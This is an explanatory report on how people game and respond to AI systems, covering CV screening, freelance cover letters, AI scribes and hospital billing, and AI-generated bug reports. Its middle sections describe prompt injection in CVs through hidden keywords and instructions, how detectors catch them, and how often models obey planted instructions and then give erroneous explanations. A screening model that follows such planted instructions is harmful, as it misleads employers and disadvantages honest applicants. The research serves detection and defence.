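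Ebrahimi and colleagues showed that an employer doesn't always gain when applicants are bad at gaming, because qualified applicants make mistakes too. Suppose the pass mark is 90 and a qualified applicant starts at 72. If they work on the wrong parts of their CV and only reach 88, the employer loses someone it wanted.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds three findings from psychology into the model. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They judge results against their own expectations, so someone just short of a threshold may make an effort while someone far below it gives up. They also misjudge probabilities, often overrating small ones.

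A decision-maker that ignores these habits can guard against gaming too much or too little. Lv and colleagues call guarding against gaming that never happens "over-defense". In the worked example, an employer that raised the mark to 90 when nobody was faking would reject every qualified applicant who scored from 70 to 89. "Under-defense" happens when people change more than the decision-maker expected. Lv and colleagues tested their method on datasets rather than live applicants, so it isn't clear how common either mistake is in hiring.

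These habits can change the earlier sums a good deal. Suppose losses feel twice as large as gains. With no checks and a mark of 70, each faked point feels as if it costs $10, so people start faking at 60 instead of 50. If the employer also catches half of the fakers, the risk of the $50 penalty cancels out the appeal of a possible interview, so nobody fakes.

Checks do little to deter people who don't know about them. Suppose now that applicants weigh losses normally but believe the employer catches only one faker in five, when it really catches half. They expect to make $70 before the cost of faking, so everyone from 56 up will try it.

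### Doing the sums for the employer's list

To use the model, the employer must estimate what an interview is worth to an applicant. If one interview in ten leads to a job, and the job pays $5,000 a year more than the applicant's next-best option, an interview is worth about $500 in the first year alone. The $100 in the worked example may therefore be too low.

Kinds of gaming also differ in how much effort they take. Padding a CV takes more effort the further an applicant is from the cut-off, because there is more to invent and more to defend at the interview. A hidden instruction to the model may take a few minutes, worth perhaps $1, whatever the applicant's honest score. If the trick works, the weakest applicant gains as much from it as someone just below the cut-off, and raising the cut-off won't stop either of them. If an interview is worth $100 and the penalty for being caught is $50,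 the trick is worth trying unless the employer catches about two-thirds of the attempts.

The CV-advice firm can spread its costs across clients. If it sends in 200 fake applications at $2 each, eight clients paying $50 each would cover the $400 cost. It can then reuse what it learns for later clients at no extra cost, so it can afford to study the screener far more thoroughly than any single applicant would.

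Money is a poor measure of some gains. A recruiter who rewords the job description to help a friend spends a few minutes and earns some gratitude, so the decision probably depends on whether anyone would notice. A manager who halves the recruiting team sees the savings in the budget at once, while the harm falls on applicants the manager never meets.

All these figures are guesses, and people won't respond to them as neatly as the model predicts. The employer can repeat each sum with a low and a high estimate and see whether the answer changes. If an entry shows a net gain under both, the employer should expect someone to try it. If it shows a gain only under the high estimate, the figure that changes the answer is worth investigating. This will often be what applicants believe about their chances of getting caught.

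## How job applicants respond to AI screening

The calculations in the previous section suggest that gaming a CV screener would be worthwhile for many applicants, provided it works and they expect to get away with it. There is now a large-scale count of how many people try one kind of gaming, hidden text.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from the systems of hireEZ, a recruitment software company. They found that 2,030 CVs, about 1 percent, contained text that software reads but a person would not see, for instance because its colour matches the page.

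| | Applicant-matching product | Employers' applicant databases |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| CVs searched | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| CVs with hidden text | 993 (1.19 percent) | 1,037 (0.91 percent) |
| Share of these with instructions to the model | 9.5 percent | 4.3 percent |

In over 90 percent of the CVs with hidden text, that text consisted only of keywords or qualifications. Lists of skills were the most common, but some applicants copied requirements from the advert or added experience and certificates. Only about 140 people out of nearly 200,000 tried to give the model an instruction. Zhang and colleagues suspect that keywords are more likely to work. Many systems first sort a CV into fields such as skills and education, and an instruction may be lost in the sorting, while a keyword still counts.

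Applicants were hiding text in their CVs before employers began screening with language models. From late 2019 to the end of 2023, between 0.6 and 0.8 percent of the CVs in the employers' databases contained hidden text, presumably aimed at ordinary keyword searches. The share rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024, then fell back to 0.67 percent by the second half of 2025. In the applicant-matching product, it fell from around 1.5 percent to around 1 percent, but the number of such CVs still grew because more people were applying. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to publicity about prompt injection and the fall to fear of detection, but they could not test either explanation.

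An applicant's background is a weak predictor of whether they will do this. The rate was about 1 percent for people with a bachelor's degree and 1.2 percent for those with a master's. Engineers and IT staff accounted for many of the cases, mainly because so many of them applied.

### How the hireEZ detectors work

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, both of which compare what a person sees with what the machine reads. The one that needs less computation starts with fixed rules that pick out tiny print, text that nearly matches its background, and text that leaves almost no ink on the page. Only about 2 percent of CVs contain such text. A language model then reads the flagged passages and judges whether each is an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a leftover watermark.

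The other detector gives a model a picture of every page, along with all the text that software extracts from the file. The model looks for text that doesn't appear in the pictures.

| Detector | Precision | Time per CV | Cost per CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, then a language model | 86.1 percent | 1.35 seconds | $0.0001 |
| Page images against extracted text | 92.7 percent | 24.82 seconds | $0.0134 |

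Precision is the share of flagged CVs that contain deliberately hidden text. The researchers estimated it by running both detectors on 62,029 CVs and checking samples by hand.

| Flagged by | CVs | Checked | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-based detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Checking 10,000 applications would cost about $1 with the cheaper detector and about $134 with the other. The image-based detector also tends to stall on very long CVs, and some of its false alarms were hallucinations in which it flagged visible text as hidden.

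Zhang and colleagues used the cheaper detector for their count and call the result a conservative lower bound because the detector must miss some cases. But about one in seven of its flags is wrong, and removing those would leave roughly 1,750 CVs, or 0.9 percent. A check of 100 unflagged CVs found no missed cases, but up to about 3 percent of all unflagged CVs could still be missed cases, which would mean more were missed than detected. One percent is a reasonable working figure, but the true rate could be somewhat lower or much higher.

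Applicants can avoid both detectors by leaving the text visible, but then a recruiter may read it. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested a different set of filters and found that every manipulation they missed was visible. This is weak evidence, because the test used 104 invented documents and a simulated screener instead of a real language model.

### Why general detectors fail

Several general-purpose detectors of prompt injection already exist. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text, to match the base rate of 1 percent. The false alarms below are calculated from the precision and recall they report. Recall is the share of genuine cases that a detector catches.

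| Detector | Caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 clean CVs |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87 | about 9,600 |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 |

DataSentinel had a recall of 87 percent but a precision of only 0.9 percent. If the 87 genuine cases it caught make up 0.9 percent of the CVs it flagged, it must have flagged about 9,700 of the 10,000. A recruiter who opened every flagged CV would save almost no work, and would do about as well by picking CVs at random.

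Because few CVs contain hidden text, most flags could be wrong even with a much better detector. One that caught the same 87 cases and wrongly flagged only 5 percent of clean CVs would still produce 495 false alarms, so only 15 percent of its flags would be right. In a laboratory test where half the CVs contained hidden text, about 95 percent of the same detector's flags would be right. The hireEZ detector's flags are right 86 percent of the time in practice because it wrongly flags only about one clean CV in 550.

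PromptArmor and PromptGuard raised few false alarms but missed nearly all the manipulation. They look for instructions, which a hidden list of skills doesn't contain, and they process only the text, so they can't tell that the list is hidden. All 100 genuine cases of manipulation came from CVs that both hireEZ detectors had caught, so the test doesn't measure how well PromptArmor and PromptGuard detect manipulation that the hireEZ detectors miss.

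### Whether the manipulation works

The hireEZ data do not record who got an interview, so they can't show whether hidden text helped anyone. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested a related question with invented candidates. They asked a model to rank ten CVs for an IT support job, then added one sentence to one CV and asked again. The sentence either praised the candidate or told the model to favour them, but added no qualifications. At first, all ten candidates had five years' experience.

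| Model | Added text | Average places gained | How often the candidate moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 86 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instruction | 4.1 | 85 percent |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | 7 percent |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction | 2.4 | 60 percent |

Baxi and colleagues then gave five of the ten candidates ten years' experience. They conclude that differences in quality weaken the effect on average. This is true of praise, but an instruction moved the less experienced candidates up by an average of 6.5 places in DeepSeek's ranking. The average starting place of five candidates out of ten can't be lower than eighth, so these candidates must have finished first or second on average, ahead of people with twice their experience.

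The main finding is that the advantage disappears as more candidates add the sentence. With DeepSeek and equally qualified candidates, the chance of moving up the ranking was close to zero once about eight of the ten CVs contained it. As with the employer's 500 interviews, the number of places is fixed, so nobody gains an edge if everyone adds the sentence. If most candidates add it, an applicant who doesn't would presumably fall in the ranking.

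Real applicants are nowhere near that point. If the hireEZ figures are typical, only about seven in 10,000 hide an instruction, so anyone who tries it has almost no rivals doing the same and stands to gain the most. But an employer with 10,000 applications would probably have its model score them one at a time, and a gain of four places out of ten might not carry over. Baxi and colleagues also didn't test hidden keywords, which are far more common than hidden instructions.

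The two models in that experiment are old. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four newer ones released for anyone to run: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. Without protection, three of the four often followed instructions in a CV.

They then tried several ways of separating the applicant's text from the employer's instructions, such as warning the model to assess the CV and not take instructions from it, or replacing the spaces in the CV with a special character to mark which words came from the applicant. Roy and colleagues report that measures like these can cut the rate at which models follow instructions in a CV from about 96 percent to below 6 percent. But the results depended on the model. The warning alone stopped every attempt on GPT-OSS-120B, while Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed the applicant's instructions when the warning and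 the special character were used together. Employers therefore need to test the model they use, and test again after an upgrade.

Reading the model's explanation is a poor safeguard. Roy and colleagues counted 93 cases in which an applicant or an unauthorised member of staff got a decision reversed, and in all 93 the model's explanation of its decision contained new errors or contradictions. In one example, it listed a requirement as met when the candidate didn't meet it, which a recruiter would notice only by opening the CV.

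### What screening software rewards

Applicants can also get help openly by asking a chatbot to write a CV that fits the advert. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested how two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, score such CVs (*Technical Annex*, 2026). Two staff members posed as applicants, one for a legal job and one for a technical job, and the group posted ten identical adverts for each job. Each applicant wrote a short CV, then had ChatGPT write another from their real job history and the full advert.

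Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July, reports that the ChatGPT versions of CVs scored higher than the human-written ones on both platforms, even though they still contained blanks for the applicant to fill in, including one in place of a degree. The biggest gap on Talenteria was 3.67 points out of 10, but this compares the best score for a ChatGPT CV with the worst for a human-written one.

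Privacy International calls this "AI favouritism", but acknowledges that keyword matching may explain it. Talenteria (2026) replied that it doesn't favour AI writing, and that a CV tailored to an advert contains more of the advert's terms. The test can't separate the two explanations, because the applicants' own CVs were bare lists of education and jobs. Including a third CV, tailored by hand, would have helped to separate them. Either way, applicants have a reason to give the advert to a chatbot.

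The platforms also gave different scores to the same CV. On Talenteria, the human-written legal CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23 for identical jobs. Privacy International later set a pass mark of 6, so the same CV could get an interview or a rejection by chance. Manatal scored the human-written technical CV more consistently, giving it 28 percent eight times out of ten, but it gave the ChatGPT version 55 percent once and 78 percent another time. This random variation gives people a reason to apply several times under slightly different details, since they need only one good score.

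Talenteria also lets employers set questions that can disqualify an applicant. The expected answer to one question about programming languages was a list of five. The test applicant named several of these along with others, and got one star out of four because Java and C# were missing and some of the languages weren't on the list. Talenteria said such questions are meant for strict requirements, such as a licence or the right to work in a country. An applicant who learns how the scoring works will be tempted to repeat the advert's list, regardless of which languages they know.

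These results come from two people's CVs on free trial accounts. Talenteria said it had since moved from GPT-4-generation models to the GPT-5 family, made its scoring criteria more specific to each job, and let recruiters override the scores. Manatal did not respond.

### When many applicants use AI

Two studies of Freelancer.com show what happens when AI-written applications become common. Employers on the site post short jobs, and freelancers reply with a price and a short cover letter. On 19 April 2023, the company introduced a tool that writes a letter tailored to the job in one click. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

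Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from January to September 2023. To measure how well a cover letter was tailored, they counted the distinctive words it shared with the job post. They estimated the effect of an AI writing tool by comparing how letters changed among freelancers with and without access to it. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool launched, so they had to assume that GPT-4's own effect on letters had stabilised by then.

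Access to the AI writing tool raised the tailoring of letters by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and actually using it raised tailoring by 1.31, a large change. Freelancers who had written the most generic letters improved the most. Few people put much work into the AI-written letters, and over three-quarters of these went out within a minute. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (a message from the employer) from about 7.4 to 7.8 percent, but this result did not hold up under further checks.

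Employers meanwhile relied less on the letters. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 percent after the launch, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for letters written without it. Freelancers who didn't use the tool therefore gained less from tailoring their letters, although some of them may have used ChatGPT. Employers who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly than newcomers.

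Employers relied more on reputation instead. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which reflects past work and reviews, grew by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled, the share that freelancers completed, or wages. These findings come from comparing the whole market before and after the launch, with no control market, so other events in 2023 may have contributed to them.

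*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers a longer period on the same site, from January 2021 to July 2024, with about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications. A language model graded the letters on nine questions, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job post. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a letter one standard deviation better than average helped a freelancer as much as asking for $26 less, in jobs that mostly paid between $30 and $250. Good letters took effort, and freelancers who put it in were more likely to complete the job successfully. After AI writing became common, employers valued good letters much less, and the letters no longer predicted who would succeed.

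Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters told employers nothing at all.

| | Observed by Cui and colleagues | Simulated by Galdin and Silbert |
|---|---|---|
| Value of letters to employers | About half as strongly linked to callbacks | None |
| Jobs filled | No clear change | 1.5 percent fewer |
| Wages | No clear change | 5 percent lower |
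| Ablest fifth of freelancers | Not measured | Hired 19 percent less often |
| Least able fifth of freelancers | Not measured | Hired 14 percent more often |

Wages fall in the simulation because more capable freelancers tend to charge more, and without a letter to show that they are worth it, they lose work to cheaper competitors.

Both sets of results can be right. Cui and colleagues studied about five months in which letters still carried some information, and a 1.5 percent drop in jobs filled would be hard to spot. They also measured how many jobs employers filled, not how able the new hires were. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability, which would make them a poor substitute for letters. If so, employers may have filled the same number of jobs with somewhat weaker people. The steady completion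 rate is some evidence against this, but a freelancer can complete a job without doing it well.

In Galdin and Silbert's records, the average winning bid was about 5 percent lower after ChatGPT's release, much as in the simulation. But the average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and the extra competition alone could have lowered bids.

A good programmer who writes poor English may use the writing tool to give a fairer picture of their ability, as the shift lead did by writing "warehouse manager" on a CV. The employer may see an equally good letter from a bad programmer who used the tool to hide a lack of interest in the job.

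The invented employer is in a weaker position than employers on Freelancer.com because its applicants have no public reviews from past clients. Cui and colleagues expect the loss of information to do more harm in markets like this, especially to people applying for their first job. If the employer responds by giving more weight to work history, those applicants will find it harder to get an interview, even if they would have done the job well.

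## How hospital billing changes with AI documentation

Organisations that run AI systems also change their behaviour in response to them. American hospitals are a useful example because insurers record every bill, so a change in billing is visible even if nobody announces it.

Many hospitals and clinics have bought ambient scribes, mainly to save clinicians' time. These tools listen to a clinician's conversation with a patient and draft the medical note. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* cites a study of 263 clinicians at six health systems, in which burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe. Hospitals also use medical notes to work out what to charge.

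### From a conversation to a bill

Suppose a woman gives birth in hospital and loses a moderate amount of blood. Her bill can grow in five steps.

1. The scribe hears the doctor mention that her blood count is low. A busy doctor typing the note might have left this out.
2. The note becomes longer. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, describes a study in which clinicians with scribes spent slightly less time on notes but produced longer ones.
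3. Coding software, which turns medical records into standard billing codes, reads the note and her laboratory results and suggests anaemia as an extra diagnosis.
4. The hospital adds the anaemia code to its claim, which moves her stay into a higher-paying category.
5. The insurer pays the higher amount or disputes it.

Nobody has to lie at any step, and her treatment may be the same as it would have been without the software.

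The fourth step depends on how American insurers pay for hospital stays. They mostly pay a fixed amount per stay, set by the patient's diagnosis-related group, a category of similar cases. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) explains that many groups have a higher-paying tier for patients with complications or other illnesses, because those patients should need more care. A secondary diagnosis, meaning a condition other than the main reason for the stay, can be enough to move a stay into that tier. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the example of a stroke patient whose record also lists kidney disease.

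For outpatient visits, the clinic instead picks a level based on how long the visit took or how difficult the medical decisions were, and higher levels pay more.

Coding intensity is the amount of illness and work that bills record for a given set of patients. Researchers may measure it by the number of diagnoses per visit or the share of visits billed at the higher levels. Upcoding means billing for more than the patient's condition or care justifies. Coding intensity can rise because of upcoding, sicker patients or better records.

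### What a scribe earns

An AI scribe costs $300 to $500 per user per month, or $3,600 to $6,000 a year, according to the health economist Hannah Neprash in NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*. Estimates of the extra revenue it brings in vary widely.

| Origin of the estimate | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|
| A study in the journal JAMA Network Open | $3,044 |
| One health system | About $12,000 |
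| A scribe company's marketing | $13,000 |

The first figure comes from Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026). The second is $1,004 a month multiplied by twelve, from a Peterson Health Technology Institute report described in Bruce's *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (2026). Wennberg and colleagues quote the third.

Extra billing of $3,044 would not cover the cost of the scribe, so the hospital would need to justify the rest by the time saved or by expecting fewer clinicians to quit. Extra billing of $12,000 would cover the cost at least twice. The larger figures probably overstate the gain, since one comes from a single health system and the other from a company selling a product. Some of the money may also come from extra visits instead of higher billing codes. Neprash expects some organisations to press clinicians to see more patients to recover the cost of the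 scribe, which would use up the time it was meant to save.

Axios reports that companies selling AI scribes first offered them as a way to save doctors time, but now openly promote the extra revenue as well. A hospital that chooses a scribe for the extra revenue will tend to buy the one that increases its billing most.

### Anaemia after childbirth

Wennberg and colleagues work with Blue Health Intelligence, a data company linked to the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers. They examined hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025 and looked closely at anaemia caused by blood loss in childbirth. They compared hospitals where this diagnosis had become at least 30 percent more common with hospitals where it had not.

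| Share of maternity stays | Fast-growing hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia diagnosis, spring 2022 | 4.0 percent | 7.9 percent |
| Anaemia diagnosis, early 2025 | 12.3 percent | 8.2 percent |
| Blood transfusion, spring 2022 | 0.8 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Blood transfusion, early 2025 | 1.2 percent | 1.1 percent |

At the fast-growing hospitals, the diagnosis became three times as common, while transfusions rose by half from a very low level. The number of diagnoses per transfusion rose from five to ten at these hospitals and stayed at about seven at the others.

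The fast-growing hospitals began with a much lower rate of diagnosis than the others, so they may have been missing cases. Catching up would account for about half of their increase. The other half is harder to explain this way, because it took them well past the rest. Some of the contrast also comes from selection, because Wennberg and colleagues picked these hospitals for their rise in diagnoses, and part of that rise may have been chance.

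A missing transfusion does not prove that a diagnosis was wrong, as Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), a group for people who manage hospital finances, points out in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026). Doctors treat many cases with iron, medication or observation instead. Transfusion data can therefore show that the number of severe cases barely changed, but they are weak evidence about mild ones.

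An audit of patients' charts is better evidence. One Blue Cross Blue Shield insurer noticed that the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity stays at one hospital system between 2022 and 2024. The insurer's own obstetrician reviewed a set of cases and found that fewer than 20 percent met the clinical criteria for the condition. That suggests serious overbilling there. But the hospital system was one of the most extreme in the country, and the insurer had money at stake, so the 20 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for hospitals in general.

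It is also uncertain how much of the increase came from AI. Wennberg and colleagues point out that the increase coincided with the spread of AI tools, but they did not group hospitals by AI use. The association's article on the same research adds that one hospital's complexity rating rose 6.7 percent after it announced its switch to AI, against 0.9 percent at other hospitals in its state, but a single hospital is weak evidence. Coding intensity was also rising from 2012 to 2019, when people did the coding by hand.

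### Why the totals differ

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers covering over 100 million people, has published two widely quoted totals. In March 2026, its *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* put the cost of more aggressive, AI-enabled coding at about $2.3 billion. In September, the association reported $942 million, according to Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*. The two totals cover different things, so the lower figure does not mean that the cost fell.

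The March total consists of $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The September total covers only hospital stays, so it should be compared with the $663 million, and by that comparison the estimate went up.

Most of that rise may come from the different periods covered. The March research used bills up to March 2025, while the September analysis ran to the end of 2025, adding nine months of AI adoption. The March estimate was also nationwide, and the September one counted only costs to Blue Cross Blue Shield companies. That difference alone would tend to make the March figure larger, so it can't explain the rise.

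About $653 million of the September total, or roughly 70 percent, came from secondary diagnoses. The similar $663 million figure from March covers a different period and all the added cost of hospital stays.

The outpatient part of the March total deserves the most caution. It makes up over 70 percent of the $2.3 billion, but the paper by Wennberg and colleagues analyses only hospital stays and does not explain how the outpatient cost was estimated.

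The estimate for hospital stays compares actual spending in 2024–25 with what spending would have been if the share of complex cases had stayed at its 2022–23 level. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 stays and is paid $10,000 for an ordinary stay and $15,000 for a complex one. If the complex share rises from 47 to 60 percent, the hospital is paid an extra $5,000 for each of 130 stays, so the estimated cost of coding intensity is $650,000. This method removes the effect of price rises, but it does not separate the effects of AI, better manual records and sicker patients.

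Trilliant Health, which advises hospitals, insurers and drug companies, studied outpatient visits at six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for returning ones. At one system, 80 percent of new-patient visits were billed at those levels by 2024.

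Trilliant Health did not compare the six systems with systems that had no scribes, and much of the period came before scribes were common. New rules for choosing a visit's level also took effect in 2021. The rules can't easily explain the whole increase, because high-level billing for returning patients kept rising from 2021 to 2024 in every category of illness. But an earlier Trilliant Health analysis found that one of the two higher codes for returning patients grew by 6.5 points across physician offices between 2018 and 2023, so much of the increase at the six systems might have happened without scribes.

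The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology, gives no comparable national total. According to *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026), the institute's October 2026 report concluded that scribes and billing tools are raising costs, and set out reforms to evidence, coverage, payment and delivery. An earlier report, in April, drew on a workshop with people from across the industry. The institute's director, Caroline Pearson, told Trang (2026) that investors, insurers and hospitals had all agreed in private that scribes increase coding intensity. This is useful evidence because hospitals have little reason to concede it falsely, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Pearson told Axios that good data for 2025 did not yet exist.

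| | Blue Cross, March 2026 | Blue Cross, September 2026 | Trilliant Health | Peterson institute, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care covered | Hospital stays and outpatient care | Hospital stays | Outpatient visits at six systems | Scribes and billing tools in general |
| Period | April 2022 to March 2025 | 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 | 2018 to 2024 | No single period |
| Source of the analysis | Insurers | Insurers | Adviser to both sides | Non-profit |
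| Result | $2.3 billion | $942 million | 7 to 20 points more high-level visits | Costs are rising; no national total |

Spread over 100 million members, $942 million comes to less than $5 per person per year. That is small compared with an American insurance premium, though the cost could grow if more hospitals bill like the fastest-growing ones.

### The hospitals' reply

The *Fact Sheet* (2026) from the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade group, argues that hospital patients really are sicker because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. It cites a rise of about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick a hospital's patients are.

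The case-mix index only weakly supports this argument because it is calculated from the diagnosis-related groups that hospitals bill. If hospitals record more diagnoses for the same patients, the index goes up. Ageing also can't explain why anaemia in new mothers tripled at some hospitals in three years and hardly changed at others.

The argument about incomplete records is stronger. Companies that sell coding tools say the tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Trilliant Health suggests that some clinicians used to bill too little because they feared prosecution for false claims. On the insurers' side, Razia Hashmi, a vice president at the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, said there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding was the more likely explanation (Muoio, 2026,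 *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

Hospitals that face the same payment rules and buy similar software can see their billing drift in the same direction without coordinating. This undermines Trilliant Health's further argument that fraud is unlikely because it would take a conspiracy between software companies or between doctors at unrelated health systems.

Some correct diagnoses raise payment even though the patient needs no extra care. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate but others make no difference to the patient's care, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The higher payment tier exists to cover the cost of extra care, but a mild condition that software finds in a single blood test may need none.

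The secondary diagnosis is therefore a proxy for the cost of treatment, and it was a better one when doctors mainly recorded the conditions they were treating. As software adds milder cases, the average patient with the code costs less to treat, but the payment stays the same. This is an example of Goodhart's law in which no entry is false, so auditing the records would not fix it. Insurers could instead lower the payment to match the new average cost.

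Hospitals accuse insurers of upcoding too, meaning that they record more serious illness than patients have in order to be paid more. The US government pays private Medicare Advantage plans more for members with more serious diagnoses. The American Hospital Association cites a finding by a congressional advisory body that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. The insurer Aetna settled a federal case over such allegations in March 2026, and Trilliant Health notes that Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million in another. This suggests that both hospitals and insurers record more illness when they are paid more for it, though it doesn't show that the hospitals' own bills are right.

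### A more independent test

A University of Minnesota study may settle some of this. It will use claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes (McDill, 2026, *New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence*). It will measure how many patients they see, how intensively they code and how much Medicare spends. The National Institute for Health Care Management Foundation is funding the study, and the researchers expected to finish in December 2026.

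The study could show whether billing changes when a hospital starts using an AI scribe, which the insurers' totals can't. It could also show how much of any added revenue comes from extra visits and how much from higher billing codes. If most of it came from extra visits, patients would at least be getting more appointments.

It probably won't settle whether the higher codes are correct. A claim lists a diagnosis but doesn't show whether the patient had it, so someone would still have to check a sample of medical records. Medicare claims will also provide little information about childbirth, the source of the insurers' most striking example.

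### How insurers respond

Insurers can downcode a bill, which means paying for a lower code than the one billed. The American Hospital Association says insurers often do this with automated rules, without reading the medical record, and frequently reverse the decision when a hospital appeals. A Blue Cross Blue Shield executive told CNBC that a qualified clinician reviews every clinical denial. Both statements could be true if insurers don't count an automatic payment reduction as a clinical denial.

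Whether a hospital appeals depends on how much money is at stake. Trilliant Health gives $10 to $40 as an example of the difference in payment between one visit level and the next. If an appeal costs $50 in staff time, a clinic that loses $30 on a correct bill won't appeal, and the insurer keeps the money. A hospital that loses $5,000 on a stay will. Insurers can therefore profit from downcoding even correct bills, provided that each sum is small. Like the higher pass mark in the hiring example, downcoding penalizes people who did nothing dishonest. It also gives them a reason to bill higher next time.

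Insurers can instead demand better evidence for a diagnosis. Wennberg and colleagues want clearer rules that link the severity on a bill to clinical measurements and treatment. But if insurers paid for anaemia only when the patient had a transfusion, hospitals would have a financial reason to give transfusions to women who could manage with iron tablets. Requiring a blood count below a set threshold would be safer because it would not reward unnecessary treatment.

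Trilliant Health proposes comparing the AI scribe's record of the visit with the insurer's documentation rules. The provider, the insurer and the patient could all see the comparison. It would catch billing codes that the conversation doesn't support, though not codes for accurate but trivial diagnoses.

Both sides keep buying software. Neprash calls this the "AI coding wars", and Whaley warns that the tools are expensive and do nothing for patients' care. In a survey by the consultancy PwC, nearly 70 percent of health plans named hospitals' and doctors' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends pushing up costs for the next year (Olsen, 2026, *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*). Mehmet Oz, who runs the agency in charge of Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing in the short term but save money later (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare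 costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

Patients can lose out in ways that neither side's accounts show. Neprash gives the example of a patient who mentions a problem during a routine check-up. If the scribe's note leads to the check-up being coded as a problem-based visit, the patient may find out only when a larger bill arrives.

### Lost skill and padded usage

Operators can also get worse at their own jobs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four clinics in Poland introduced it to point out possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three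 months after.

The six-point drop matters because a missed adenoma can turn into cancer. One explanation is that doctors who get used to AI prompts search less carefully without them. But the two periods involved different patients, and the clinics did more examinations in the later one, so doctors may have been more rushed. The study also can't show whether the doctors would recover after a few weeks without the AI.

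The hypothetical employer should also list loss of skill, because recruiters who always start from the model's ranking could get worse at judging CVs, even if they still open every one.

Staff may also inflate their use of AI if managers measure it. Suppose an employer wants a return on its new software and tells each recruiter to run 40 queries a week. A recruiter who needs only 25 can make up the rest by asking the model to summarise CVs they have already read. The employer pays for 15 pointless queries, and its usage figures overstate the useful work by 60 percent. If managers rely on those figures when they decide whether to halve the recruiting team, the extra queries will strengthen the case for cutting the recruiters' jobs.

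## When AI makes submissions cheap and review stays slow

An insurer can use software to check the bills that a hospital's software produces, but many other organisations rely on a person to read what the public sends them. AI has made it much easier to write a plausible submission than to check whether it is right.

Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a talk by the lead developer of the free software project curl, quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If a security engineer spent half an hour on each, the review would cost $128,000 before any fixes, about 400 times as much as the scan.

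Half an hour may be too little time to review a report. Stenberg says each report to curl takes hours or days, because someone has to understand the claim, test it, and decide whether the mistake is a security flaw an attacker could use or an ordinary bug.

### Review time per real flaw

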